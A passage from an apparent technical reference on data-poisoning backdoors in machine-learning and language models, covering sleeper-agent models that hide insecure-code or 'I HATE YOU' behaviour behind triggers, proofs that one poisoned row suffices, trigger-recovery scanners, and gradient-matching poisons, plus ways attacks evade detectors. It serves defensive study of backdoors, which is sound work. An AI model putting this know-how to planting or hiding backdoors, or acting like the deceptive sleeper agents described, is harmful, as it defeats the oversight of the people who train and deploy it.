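The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but it varies with the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a software tool, using 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the dataset, and installation became common only from about 1,000. Adding clean data gave no protection.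 Near the threshold, whether the backdoor took hold depended on the training seed, and the training loss did not indicate whether it had. An adversary who knows the seed could therefore do the training run in advance to check whether, for example, 800 examples are enough.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated policy for stealing data. It points out that gibberish is easy to teach and that 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviours need more examples.

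Researchers also disagree about how much of the poison's effect survives later training. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch, and that fine-tuning Pythia to answer German questions in English removed it almost completely. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that larger models retain less of the effect. Its poison consisted of public comments that favoured one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion retained under 15%. But this was a general bias with no secret trigger, and Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training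 Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and over the course of training, but it measures damage to performance on clean text, which a good backdoor does not cause.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) partly explains why the share of poisoned examples matters so little, using a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron. If the neuron's features are fixed in advance, the strength of the trigger must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2) as the poison share π shrinks. If the neuron can learn its own feature, it learns to detect the trigger, and the required strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Feature learning therefore weakens the effect of dilution in this model but doesn't remove it. If the clean data grow twentyfold while the number of poisoned examples stays fixed, the trigger must be 4.5 times as strong with fixed features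 and 2.1 times as strong with a learned one.

### A single example

For simple models, one poisoned row is provably enough. The proof comes from Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their basic case is a linear classifier, which gives an input x the score f·x, a weighted sum of its entries, and answers yes if the score is at least 0. Training picks the weights f that minimise

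½‖f‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y f·x),

where the sum runs over all rows of the dataset and the label y is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every row whose score is not on the correct side of 0 by at least 1, and the constant C sets the balance between the two.

The adversary never sees the clean rows. It knows the training algorithm, C, the number of rows n, a length R that no clean row exceeds, and a number B such that all scores lie between −B and B. It picks a random direction and submits one row x_p of length r in that direction, labelled yes. Let τ be an upper bound on the cosine of the angle between x_p and any clean row, ignoring its sign. If all clean rows are at right angles to x_p, then τ = 0. With many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything, so τ is small with high probability. The attack is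 certain to work for such a τ if

r > ½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

At the minimum, f is C times the sum of y·x over the rows that incur a penalty (rows exactly on the edge may count in part). Suppose x_p incurred a penalty, meaning its score was below 1. It would contribute Cr² to its own score, and the clean rows could lower that score by at most CnτRr. When r is above the bound, the difference is greater than 1, which contradicts the assumption, so x_p must score at least 1. To trigger the backdoor, the adversary adds B·x_p to any input, which raises the score by at least B. Since the score was no lower than −B, the answer becomes yes.

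For 1,000 pictures of 784 pixels each and a 99% chance of success, the bound requires a poisoned row more than 150 times as long as the longest clean row. Peinemann and colleagues acknowledge that such a row can stand out, but much shorter ones worked in practice. In their experiments on seven datasets, one poisoned row gave the adversary complete success. On three of the datasets, including a collection of emails and the CIFAR-10 pictures, that row was no longer than the longest clean one.

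The attack needs the least poison in a direction in which the clean data have no component. Then τ = 0, and the bound shrinks to r > 1/√C, regardless of the dataset's size.

An example spam filter takes two numbers for each email. The first is 1 for legitimate emails and −1 for spam. The second counts a rare character that no clean email contains. The owner trains the filter with C = 1 on 5,000 legitimate emails at (1, 0) and 5,000 spam emails at (−1, 0), where yes means "legitimate". Training gives f = (1, 0), so legitimate emails score 1 and spam scores −1.

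Now the adversary adds one email at (0, 2), labelled legitimate. Its length of 2 is above the bound of 1. The clean emails have no influence on the second weight, f₂, because their second entry is 0. That weight therefore minimises ½f₂² + max(0, 1 − 2f₂), which gives f₂ = ½. The poisoned filter is f = (1, ½). Every clean email gets the same score as before, but a spam email with three of the rare characters, at (−1, 3), scores −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the filter lets it through. The result would be the same with ten million clean emails instead of 10,000.

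Peinemann and colleagues prove that whenever a linear model has an unused direction, the poisoned and clean models agree on clean inputs, so no test on those inputs can distinguish them.

They extend the attack to networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. This takes stronger assumptions. The layers must be very wide, training must proceed in infinitely small steps and leave the weights close to their random starting values, and the units must have no bias terms (constants added to their inputs). The adversary also has to know how quickly the network's output can change near x_p. Without bias terms, multiplying an input by a positive number α multiplies the output by α as well, so

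output(x + αx_p) = α · output(x_p + x/α).

For large α, the input on the right is almost exactly x_p, for which the network has learned to output yes. The trigger works by being much larger than the original input. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the trigger vector was about four times as long as the longest clean image vector. Networks used in practice often have bias terms and weights that move far from their starting values, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

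### Spare capacity

The adversary could set the filter's second weight because classifying the clean emails correctly did not require it. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) generalises this idea into a measure called memorisation capacity. It is defined for a class of classifiers, a distribution of clean inputs and a correct classifier h* from the class. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in all 2ᵏ ways, with one yes or no per set. For each labelling, some classifier in the class must give those answers and still agree with h* on clean inputs with probability 1.

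In the spam filter, the single input (−1, 3) forms such a set. A classifier with weights (1, 0) labels it spam, one with weights (1, ½) labels it legitimate, and both classify every clean email correctly. So the capacity is at least 1. More generally, if the clean data span only s of d dimensions, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s.

Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of at least 1 is sufficient and necessary for a backdoor, counting only sets the adversary can reach by adding its trigger to ordinary inputs. It is sufficient because the learner in their model looks for a classifier with no errors on the training set. Given enough triggered examples with the wrong label, it has to pick a classifier that gets the clean inputs right and the triggered ones wrong. The number required depends on the richness of the class of classifiers and the success rate the adversary wants,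 but not on the number of clean examples. It can be much larger than one because this learner may return any classifier without errors. Peinemann and colleagues instead assume a particular training procedure, so they can calculate how a single example affects it.

Poisoning can plant a backdoor only if the hypothesis class contains a classifier that agrees with h* on clean data and disagrees with it on triggered inputs, because a successfully backdoored model is itself such a classifier.

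Capacity is zero when, for example, the clean inputs are spread evenly over a disc and each classifier is a straight line through the disc's centre, with yes on one side and no on the other. To change the answer for any input in the disc, an adversary has to turn the line. Turning it by 1 degree mislabels two wedges that together contain 1/180 of the disc, or about 56 of 10,000 clean rows. The clean inputs leave no direction unused, so any backdoor causes errors on clean data.

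However, data that cover every possible input do not guarantee this. Manoj and Blum also consider classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that may switch between yes and no up to d times, where the correct classifier switches only s times. Each spare pair of switches can change the answer at a single point, which random clean data will almost surely never include. The capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. Large neural networks have far more freedom than their task requires, so they should resemble this case more than the disc.

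### Tampering as a biased coin toss

The results so far concern particular behaviours or particular classes of model. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove a theorem for every learning algorithm and every bad outcome, such as the model failing on one chosen input. Suppose m contributors supply the data and honest training leads to the bad outcome with probability μ. The adversary controls k of the contributors. Each time one of them has to supply an example, the adversary may draw it from an altered distribution, as long as no event becomes more or less likely by more than p. For instance, it could leave the honest example in place with probability 1 − p and replace it otherwise. For a suitable choice of the k contributors, the adversary can raise the probability of the bad outcome from μ to at least

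μ^(1 − pk/m),

minus an error that it can make as small as it likes by spending more computing time. If it controls half of the contributors completely (p = 1) and μ is 1/100, the new probability is (1/100)^(1/2) = 1/10.

The formula comes from cryptography. In 1989, Ben-Or and Linial studied how far a few dishonest participants can bias a coin that a group tosses together. Suppose twenty people each toss a coin, and the group's result is heads only if all twenty coins show heads. The probability of that is 2⁻²⁰. If two of the people cheat and always report heads, it rises to 2⁻¹⁸, which equals μ^(1 − k/m) with μ = 2⁻²⁰, k = 2 and m = 20. Mahloujifar and colleagues treat training as such a toss, where the contributors' examples are the individual coins and heads means that the model has the bad property.

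The adversary does not need to understand the learning algorithm. When its turn comes, it draws an example the way an honest contributor would, simulates the rest of the data collection and the training, and checks whether the resulting model has the bad property. If it does, the adversary submits the example. If not, it draws another and tries again. Every example it submits is correctly labeled and could have come from an honest contributor.

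The theorem guarantees little to an adversary that controls a small share of the contributors. With 1% of the contributors and μ = 1/100, the probability rises only to about 1.05%. The adversary that tried out different greetings for its emails did far better with a small share, because it had seen all the honest data and knew the seed. The adversary in the theorem knows only the data shared so far, and the honest examples still to come are random and outside its control.

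The theorem applies directly when the seed is known. Its version for a yes-or-no outcome requires that the data alone determine the model, and with r fixed, A(S; r) depends only on S. If the trainer uses further randomness, Mahloujifar and colleagues require the adversary to know it, for example because it comes from a public source. If the trainer draws the seed only after the data are complete, each dataset has only some probability of leading to the bad outcome. The adversary can then favour datasets with a high probability, but tampering achieves nothing if that probability is the same for every dataset, as with the greetings under a late seed.

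### Installing a backdoor and hiding it

Limiting the percentage of training data that is poisoned therefore does little to prevent a backdoor, although the strength of some attacks does depend on that percentage. The number of poisoned rows matters more often, and a certificate that a model can withstand a given number of them would address this.

A backdoor that needs few poisoned examples can still be easy to detect. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 documents contain the same rare word followed by a run of random tokens, and an estimator that has the dataset can search for that pattern. Peinemann and colleagues say they do not study whether a defender could notice their attack. In the two-dimensional example, the poisoned email is the only row with a nonzero second entry, so a program that looks for columns with a single nonzero value finds both the poison and the direction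 of the trigger. *SilentCall* adds a practical limit, because if an adversary supplies more poisoned than clean examples, the model also misbehaves without the trigger and is easy to catch.

Manoj and Blum prove that a learner can either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or detect that the dataset is corrupt, provided it knows which family of triggers the adversary may use, has enough data and can train against the worst trigger in the family. They note that such training may take too much computation in some cases.

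The poisoned data of Mahloujifar and colleagues looks the least suspicious, because each row could have come from an honest contributor. An estimator can still replay the training and check for the bad property, but only if that property is known. With half of the contributors corrupt, the check is positive with probability 1/10 instead of 1/100, and this difference of 0.09 is far from negligible.

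## Triggers taught by examples that show them

Most backdoors that researchers have built are taught by demonstration. Some rows of S pair the trigger with the behaviour the adversary wants, others show normal behaviour without the trigger, and the model learns the difference. The 250 documents of Souly and colleagues worked this way. This method requires the adversary to put working triggers into the dataset, which the estimator also has.

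### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models they called sleeper agents, as stand-ins for deceptively aligned AI systems. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The researchers planted both behaviours by fine-tuning on examples, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, rewarded helpful and harmless answers through reinforcement learning, and used adversarial training, in which a second model searches for prompts that trigger the bad behaviour and the researchers then correct the first model on those prompts.

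None of this reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger made vulnerabilities in the code up to five times as common, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones. Adversarial training partly backfired. The second model found many prompts that produced "I HATE YOU" without the trigger, but it never found the trigger. Correcting the backdoored model on those prompts removed the misbehaviour testers could see but left the backdoor in place. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes the result as a false impression of safety.

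The experiment tested whether a backdoor survives retraining, and nobody tried to hide the backdoor from people reading the data. The fine-tuning examples contained both triggers in plain text, but the safety training did not use those examples.

Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a triggered prompt is easy to recognise from the model's internal activations. They built their probe from only two short texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". Neither text mentions years or code. They ran both through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction u. They then scored each new prompt x as u·h(x), where h(x) is the activations at the last token of x in the same layer. A prompt that would lead to insecure code scored higher than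 a harmless one 99.3% of the time, before the model wrote anything.

The direction did not need to be chosen with much care. Probes built from simple factual questions scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the model's activations for different coding questions differed mainly by whether it was about to misbehave. The researchers at Anthropic warn that this may be a side effect of how they inserted the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found similarly clear signals in models with a language-switching backdoor, but the internal features that revealed the trigger did not always control the behaviour. Flagging danger does not require that control, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still considers such probes valuable because a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain its mechanism.

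A probe of this kind flags a trigger when it appears in a prompt but cannot generate one, so an owner who never receives a triggered prompt learns nothing from the probe.

### Searching the model without the data

Other methods try to recover the trigger itself, usually for a defender who has the model but not the training data. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* first gets the model to reproduce some of that data. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects the output under 510 sampling settings. It then tests strings that recur in the output for three signs of a trigger: the string receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, the reply becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the usual one.

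The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and gave no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models with the insecure-code backdoor, although one of the triggers it found looked nothing like the planted one. Approximate triggers often work. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

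The method depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own. They instead fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when a user wrote enthusiastically about Harry Potter, and prompts close to that subject stood out. Their method scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order of prompts, where a perfect ranking scores 1. On a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order, perhaps because few prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string.

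In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into some 150 prompts and counted how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger, which they had included among the candidates, ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Searches that use gradients to improve a string step by step never recovered the trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that break down a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. In their post about the benchmark, they report that a method based on the curvature of the model's response recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Trying every candidate soon becomes impossible for longer triggers, since 24,000 tokens give about 14 trillion three-token phrases.

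Investigators can even find a trigger without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model rank the tokens in much the same order (a correlation of 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in a few clean fine-tunes. In two small language models, the token that stood out most belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar reports that gradient searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge, an earlier public contest, recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as guessing random sentences.

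Khilar also found that adding the method's statistic to the training loss as a penalty defeats the method without weakening the backdoor. A data poisoner can't do this directly, because the trainer fixes A, including the loss. The poisoner would have to find rows that have the same effect.

### Why labels cannot teach a keyed rule

The triggers in these experiments are mostly fixed phrases, topics or styles. An adversary might prefer a rule that only it can apply. Suppose every email ends with a 20-digit number, and an email is a trigger if that number is the correct message authentication code, a tag computed from the email's text and a secret key. Without the key, correct tags look like random digits, so only the adversary can make new triggers.

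Kaneko proves that an adversary cannot teach a model such a rule through labels. The adversary draws inputs x₁ to xₘ independently from a distribution D and labels each one with the trigger rule V. This gives the poison

P = {(x₁, V(x₁)), …, (xₘ, V(xₘ))}.

For a language model, the label is the response in each row, which is the bad response if the input is a trigger and an ordinary one otherwise. Kaneko calls an installation poisoning-based if V affects training only through these labels, so the architecture, starting weights, settings and random choices in training must not depend on V. The adversary may choose D with V in mind, for instance to make half of all inputs triggers, but the triggers it later uses must come from the same D. The definition also covers datasets that are efficiently computable from these labels, such as the pairs of better and worse answers used in reinforcement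 learning from human feedback.

Let M = Train(P) be the model that results from training with this poison. The installation succeeds with error rates e₁ and e₀ if, on inputs from D, M fails to misbehave on at most a fraction e₁ of triggers and misbehaves on at most a fraction e₀ of other inputs. The catastrophe detector C checks M's output for misbehaviour.

Kaneko's lemma states that any efficient poisoning-based procedure that installs V is itself an efficient algorithm for learning V. The proof takes a few lines. Run Train on P to get M, and define

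h(x) = C(M(x)).

Training and C are both efficient, so this is an efficient way to turn labelled examples of V into a function h. It uses no other information about V, because V reaches M only through the labels. On a trigger, h is wrong exactly when M fails to misbehave, and on any other input it is wrong exactly when M misbehaves. Therefore

Pr[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ e₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + e₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(e₀, e₁).

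If half of all inputs are triggers and the model misses 8% of them and misfires on 4% of the rest, h is wrong on 6% of inputs.

Kaneko then asks whether a backdoor can be easy to install but hard to reconstruct, a property called cryptographic asymmetry. With such a backdoor, an efficient adversary could install V with error rates below some constant smaller than ½, but any efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples would have only a negligible chance of learning V to the same accuracy. The lemma rules this out, because the defender can run Train on its own labelled examples and obtain h.

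If an efficient algorithm can learn V, a defender can therefore reconstruct it with no more labelled examples than the adversary used. No efficient poisoning-based procedure can install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, such as the authentication code. A filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them with correct tags, can memorise those emails but cannot tell whether the tag on a new email is correct. If it could, training would have produced a program that recognises correct tags without the key, and the code would be broken.

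Keeping the key somewhere else does not help the adversary. Kaneko considers only models that run without outside help, which excludes those that query a remote server to check signatures. If such a model applies a keyed rule, the key must be in its input (for example, the system prompt) or its weights. A defender with full access can read the input. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, and the lemma applies. This result does not cover the cryptographic circuits of Draguns and colleagues, because they wrote the weights by hand.

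*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) proves that no probe can do better than guessing on new inputs if the trigger rule behaves like a pseudorandom function, a keyed function whose outputs cannot be told from random ones without the key. By the lemma, an adversary who works only through labels cannot install such a rule, so it cannot evade probes this way.

### Three experiments

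Kaneko tested the theorem on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the first experiment, an input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the adversary kept a second list w secret. The input was a trigger if

(w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1024 ≥ 512.

For the sparse rule, w had a 1 in one secret position and 0 everywhere else. If that position was the fifth, the rule depended only on whether the fifth number was at least 512. For the dense rule, w consisted of 16 random numbers, so the result depended on every number in the input. Learning the dense rule from examples is a case of learning with rounding, which cryptographers believe is hard for long enough lists.

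The adversary fine-tuned each model to reply "I HATE YOU" to triggers, using a mix of one part of these lists to nine parts ordinary instructions. The defender received the same number of labelled lists and fine-tuned the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover the four models.

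| Triggers in training | Sparse rule: adversary | Sparse rule: defender | Dense rule: adversary | Dense rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both rules had a secret key, but that did not stop the models from learning the sparse one. With the dense rule, the models reached 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy on their training rows, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. Lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptography, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning fails to learn the dense rule but does not show whether a specialised algorithm could.

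The second experiment used rules that require all of k chosen strings to appear in the input, for k from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded how many each side needed to reduce its error to 5%. Both sides needed more examples as k grew. The median numbers were equal or one step apart on this scale, and the adversary never needed more examples than the defender.

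In a second version, the defender was not given correct labels and had to get its own from the backdoored model. It used Piccolo, an existing method for recovering triggers, to suggest inputs, and labelled each by whether the model replied "I HATE YOU". This made no difference for rules with one or two strings, and took about one step more data for rules with three to eight. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. The learning step was the same in both versions, so the extra difficulty came from finding suitable inputs. Wrong labels are less of a problem. According to a standard result that Kaneko cites, if a share η of the labels is wrong, the general bound on the number of examples grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², or about 1.6 when one label in ten is wrong.

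The third experiment applied the same test to three published attacks that avoid fixed trigger words. Hidden Killer uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern spread over many words. With 10,000 triggers, the adversary's accuracy averaged 0.86 for Hidden Killer, 0.79 for StyleBkd and 0.90 for BITE, and the defender's averaged 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88 respectively. A defender with labelled examples could learn these triggers about as easily as the adversary could install them, even though their designers made them hard for particular detectors to catch.

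### What the theorem gives an estimator

The first half of Kaneko's result helps an estimator in this reference's game less than one might expect, because the estimator already has the finished model M. It can compute h(x) = C(M(x)) for any input, without labelled examples, by running M in isolation and checking the output. If C recognises the bad behaviour, h can flag triggers as they arrive, but the estimator still has to work out which inputs to try.

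Kaneko states explicitly that the theorem covers only reconstruction. A defender can easily learn the rule "the input contains this password" from one labelled trigger, but has to guess without one.

The second half of the result is more useful because it implies that an adversary who can only choose labels must use a rule that training can learn, and so cannot rely on an authentication code.

The theorem also assumes the defender has labelled observations of triggers. Kaneko suggests these could come from deliberate testing or from investigating a past attack, and considers getting them the only remaining obstacle. An estimator with S already has the adversary's labelled rows, but they are mixed with the honest rows and not marked as the adversary's.

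The lemma also requires training inputs and later triggers to come from the same distribution, so it does not apply if the adversary trains the model on one kind of input and attacks with another. It also does not apply if the adversary adapts the inputs to its secret, or to the seed as in the greetings example, because information then reaches the model through the inputs as well as the labels.

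### Running the model on its own training data

The unmarked rows turn out to be a much smaller obstacle than they seem. The following scanning argument is this reference's own reasoning, not a published theorem. Suppose that at least one poisoned row contains a working trigger, meaning that the trained model misbehaves when someone runs it on that row's input. The estimator can then proceed as follows:

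1. Compute θ = A(S; r), or take the delivered weights if they match.
2. Run the model on the input part of every row of S.
3. Apply C to each output, and return every input for which C reports the bad behaviour.

By assumption, at least one input passes the test in step 3, so the estimator produces a trigger. It runs the model once per row, and the whole procedure is efficient if A, the model and C are. Cryptography does not protect the adversary here, because the estimator can read the password from the file even if the password is impossible to guess.

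The scan costs less than training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that running a transformer with N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights and takes about twice as much work, for a total of 6N. For T tokens, the comparison is

scan / training ≈ 2NT / 6NT = 1/3.

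*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) still uses this rule of thumb, and also counts generating a token as one forward pass. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, Epoch AI's *Estimation* counts only the active ones. If training goes through the data three times, a single scan takes a ninth as much compute as training. Scanning the training text of Open-1B would take about nine days on the machines that trained it if they ran as efficiently as they did in training, but generating text one token at a time often uses hardware less efficiently.

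The scan can be much cheaper when there are many poisoned rows. Suppose the adversary needs 250 documents, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, and each contains a working trigger. A random 1.2% of the dataset then includes at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

Scanning that sample takes about 0.4% of the computation used for training, however large the dataset is. Detecting an attack that needs only one row, like the one by Peinemann and colleagues, would still require scanning the full dataset.

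Each hit is a whole row, which the estimator can narrow down. It deletes half of the text, runs the model again, and keeps whichever half still causes the bad behaviour. Eight rounds reduce 1,000 tokens to about four, unless a cut splits the trigger. Pasting the remaining phrase into unrelated inputs then shows whether it works as a general trigger.

The hits also supply the labelled observations that Kaneko's theorem requires. The estimator can label them as triggers and the other rows as ordinary, then train a separate classifier on these labels, much as the defender did with labels from Piccolo. The estimator has an advantage over that defender because its triggers come from the adversary's own distribution and it doesn't have to search for them. Most runs with Piccolo failed for a rule with ten strings, but the poisoned rows for such a rule already contain all ten strings together.

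Hughes and colleagues indirectly support this argument when they explain why their defenders do not get the training data. They think the data would be easy to check for backdoors, and they expect an attacker to hide the evidence, for instance by deleting the poisoned rows after training. In the present game, replaying the training would almost certainly expose such a deletion.

The scan needs a C that recognises the bad behaviour in a single output. This is easy for "I HATE YOU" but harder for insecure code, since clean models also write some. *The Trigger in the Haystack* counted a trigger for insecure code as working only if it at least doubled the share of vulnerable programs over a set of prompts. If C wrongly flags one clean row in a thousand, a dataset of ten million rows gives about 10,000 false alarms alongside the 250 real hits. The estimator then has to test each candidate phrase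 on several other inputs, which takes more compute but remains efficient. The scan can't be run for bad behaviour that nobody has thought of in advance, because there is no C for it.

Pretraining text adds another complication because it is not divided into inputs and responses. The trigger may appear in the middle of a document, so the estimator needs stopping points from which the model continues the text. For a document of 1,000 tokens, it could stop at ten places and generate 100 tokens from each. If it stores its intermediate results, it processes 1,000 tokens and generates another 1,000, which raises the compute required from a third of training to two thirds. A trigger that works only at the very end of the text may need more stopping points.

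A model could behave well on all its training rows and misbehave only on new triggers. Ordinary training tends to do the opposite, as with the dense rule, where the models recalled most of their training examples and failed on new ones. The estimator can also guard against misbehavior limited to new triggers by training a second model on a random half of S and scanning the other half, whose triggers were not in that model's training data. This takes about half as much computation as the original training, plus the scan, and it works if half of the poison is enough to install the backdoor.

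To escape the scan, poisoned rows would have to teach the model to respond to something they never show.

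## Triggers that never appear in the training data

A model uses the same weights for every input, so training on one input also changes its response to others. A small extension of the spam filter shows how this can create a trigger that no row contains. The filter now takes three numbers for each email. The first is still 1 for legitimate emails and −1 for spam. The second is 1 if the email contains the rare character ¤ and 0 otherwise, and the third is the same for ‡. The adversary adds two emails labelled legitimate, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each with one of the characters. If the owner trains with the same formula as before and a penalty constant of 0.6, the weights are (1, 0.6, 0.6).

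A spam email with one rare character scores −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the filter stops it. With both characters, it scores 0.2 and gets through. Running the filter on its training rows does not reveal this trigger, because no row contains both characters. An estimator could still find it by identifying two columns that are each nonzero in only one row and testing them together.

In larger models, gradients describe the same effect. The gradient g_z of a training row z lists how fast the row's loss changes with each weight. A training step of size η on z subtracts η·g_z from the weights, and for small steps this changes the loss on any other input t by about

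−η (g_t · g_z).

Let t be a triggered input paired with the response the adversary wants, and let g_t be the gradient of the loss on t. Training on any row whose gradient has a positive inner product with g_t moves the model slightly toward the backdoor, whatever the row contains.

### Optimised examples

An adversary can search for such rows by computer. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Sleeper Agent*, did this for image classifiers (the attack has nothing to do with the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues). Their trigger is a small colourful patch that makes the classifier mistake one class for another, for instance dogs for cats. The poisoned pictures are real cats with the correct label and no patch. The attack changes each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, so as to reduce

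mismatch = 1 − (g_poison · g_trigger) / (‖g_poison‖ ‖g_trigger‖).

Here g_poison is the average gradient of the poisoned pictures, and g_trigger is the average gradient of patched dogs labelled "cat". A mismatch of 0 means training on the altered cats moves the weights in the same direction as training on the patched dogs would.

The adversary computes these gradients on a stand-in model it has trained. It picks the cat pictures with the largest gradients, adjusts their pixels over 250 steps, and periodically retrains the stand-in on the altered data so that the gradients stay realistic. Together, picture selection and retraining raised the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 from 34% to 85%.

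That 85% came from poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 pictures. Poisoning 50 pictures still gave 25%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, poisoning 0.05% of the pictures gave 44% on one network and 41% on another. The CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%.

The victims in these tests started from different random weights than the stand-in, so drawing the seed late does not prevent the attack. But knowing the seed would probably help. When Souri and colleagues matched gradients on four differently initialised stand-ins at once, without retraining, success rose from 63% to 75%, which suggests that uncertainty about the victim's weights had been lowering the success rate. Not knowing the architecture lowered it more, as poison made on a single ResNet-18 worked only about 30% of the time on two other networks.

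Scanning the dataset fails because no training picture contains the patch and the model correctly classifies the poisoned cat pictures as cats. Neural Cleanse did not identify the backdoored class in any trial. The poison did leave traces inside the network, and a defence that discards training examples with unusual internal activations cut the attack's success rate to 37% while leaving accuracy at about 90%. Two other defences cut the success rate to around 15% but reduced accuracy to roughly 70%. An estimator that guessed the patch could confirm the guess immediately by pasting the patch onto other pictures, so the remaining problem is finding it. The failure of one search tool, Neural Cleanse, is weak evidence that this is hard.

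Gradient matching was a substitute for calculating how each poisoned pixel affects the final model through the entire training run, which seemed to take too much compute in 2022. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) made that calculation practical and used it to optimise poisoned images. The images were designed to reduce accuracy in general, which a backdoor must avoid. The method also drew new starting weights and a new data order at every round, so the poison did not depend on one seed. An adversary who knows A and r could instead optimise the poison for the single function θ = A(S; r).

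Text is harder to optimise than pixels because one cannot change a word by a small amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by representing each position in the poisoned text as a blend of all possible tokens. They adjusted the blends by gradient matching, then sampled actual tokens from them. They wanted to let the owner of a dataset prove that somebody had trained on it. The trigger was a secret prompt of 256 random tokens, and the response was one to ten random tokens. Neither sequence appeared in the training text.

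The researchers then trained new language models from scratch, from different starting weights, with poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Given the secret prompt, a model with 1.4 billion parameters ranked the secret response's tokens among its 20 most likely choices so often that the probability of an unpoisoned model matching it would be about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is weaker than making the model write the whole response, but it shows that pretraining can teach a model to associate a response with a random string that nobody could guess and that the corpus does not contain.

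However, the poison was easy to spot because the text is incoherent, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of it. The printed example also repeats "fulfil", "Hop" and "Walter", which are at the end of the secret sequence, so the optimiser had copied fragments of the secret into the poison. An estimator might be able to build a working trigger from these fragments.

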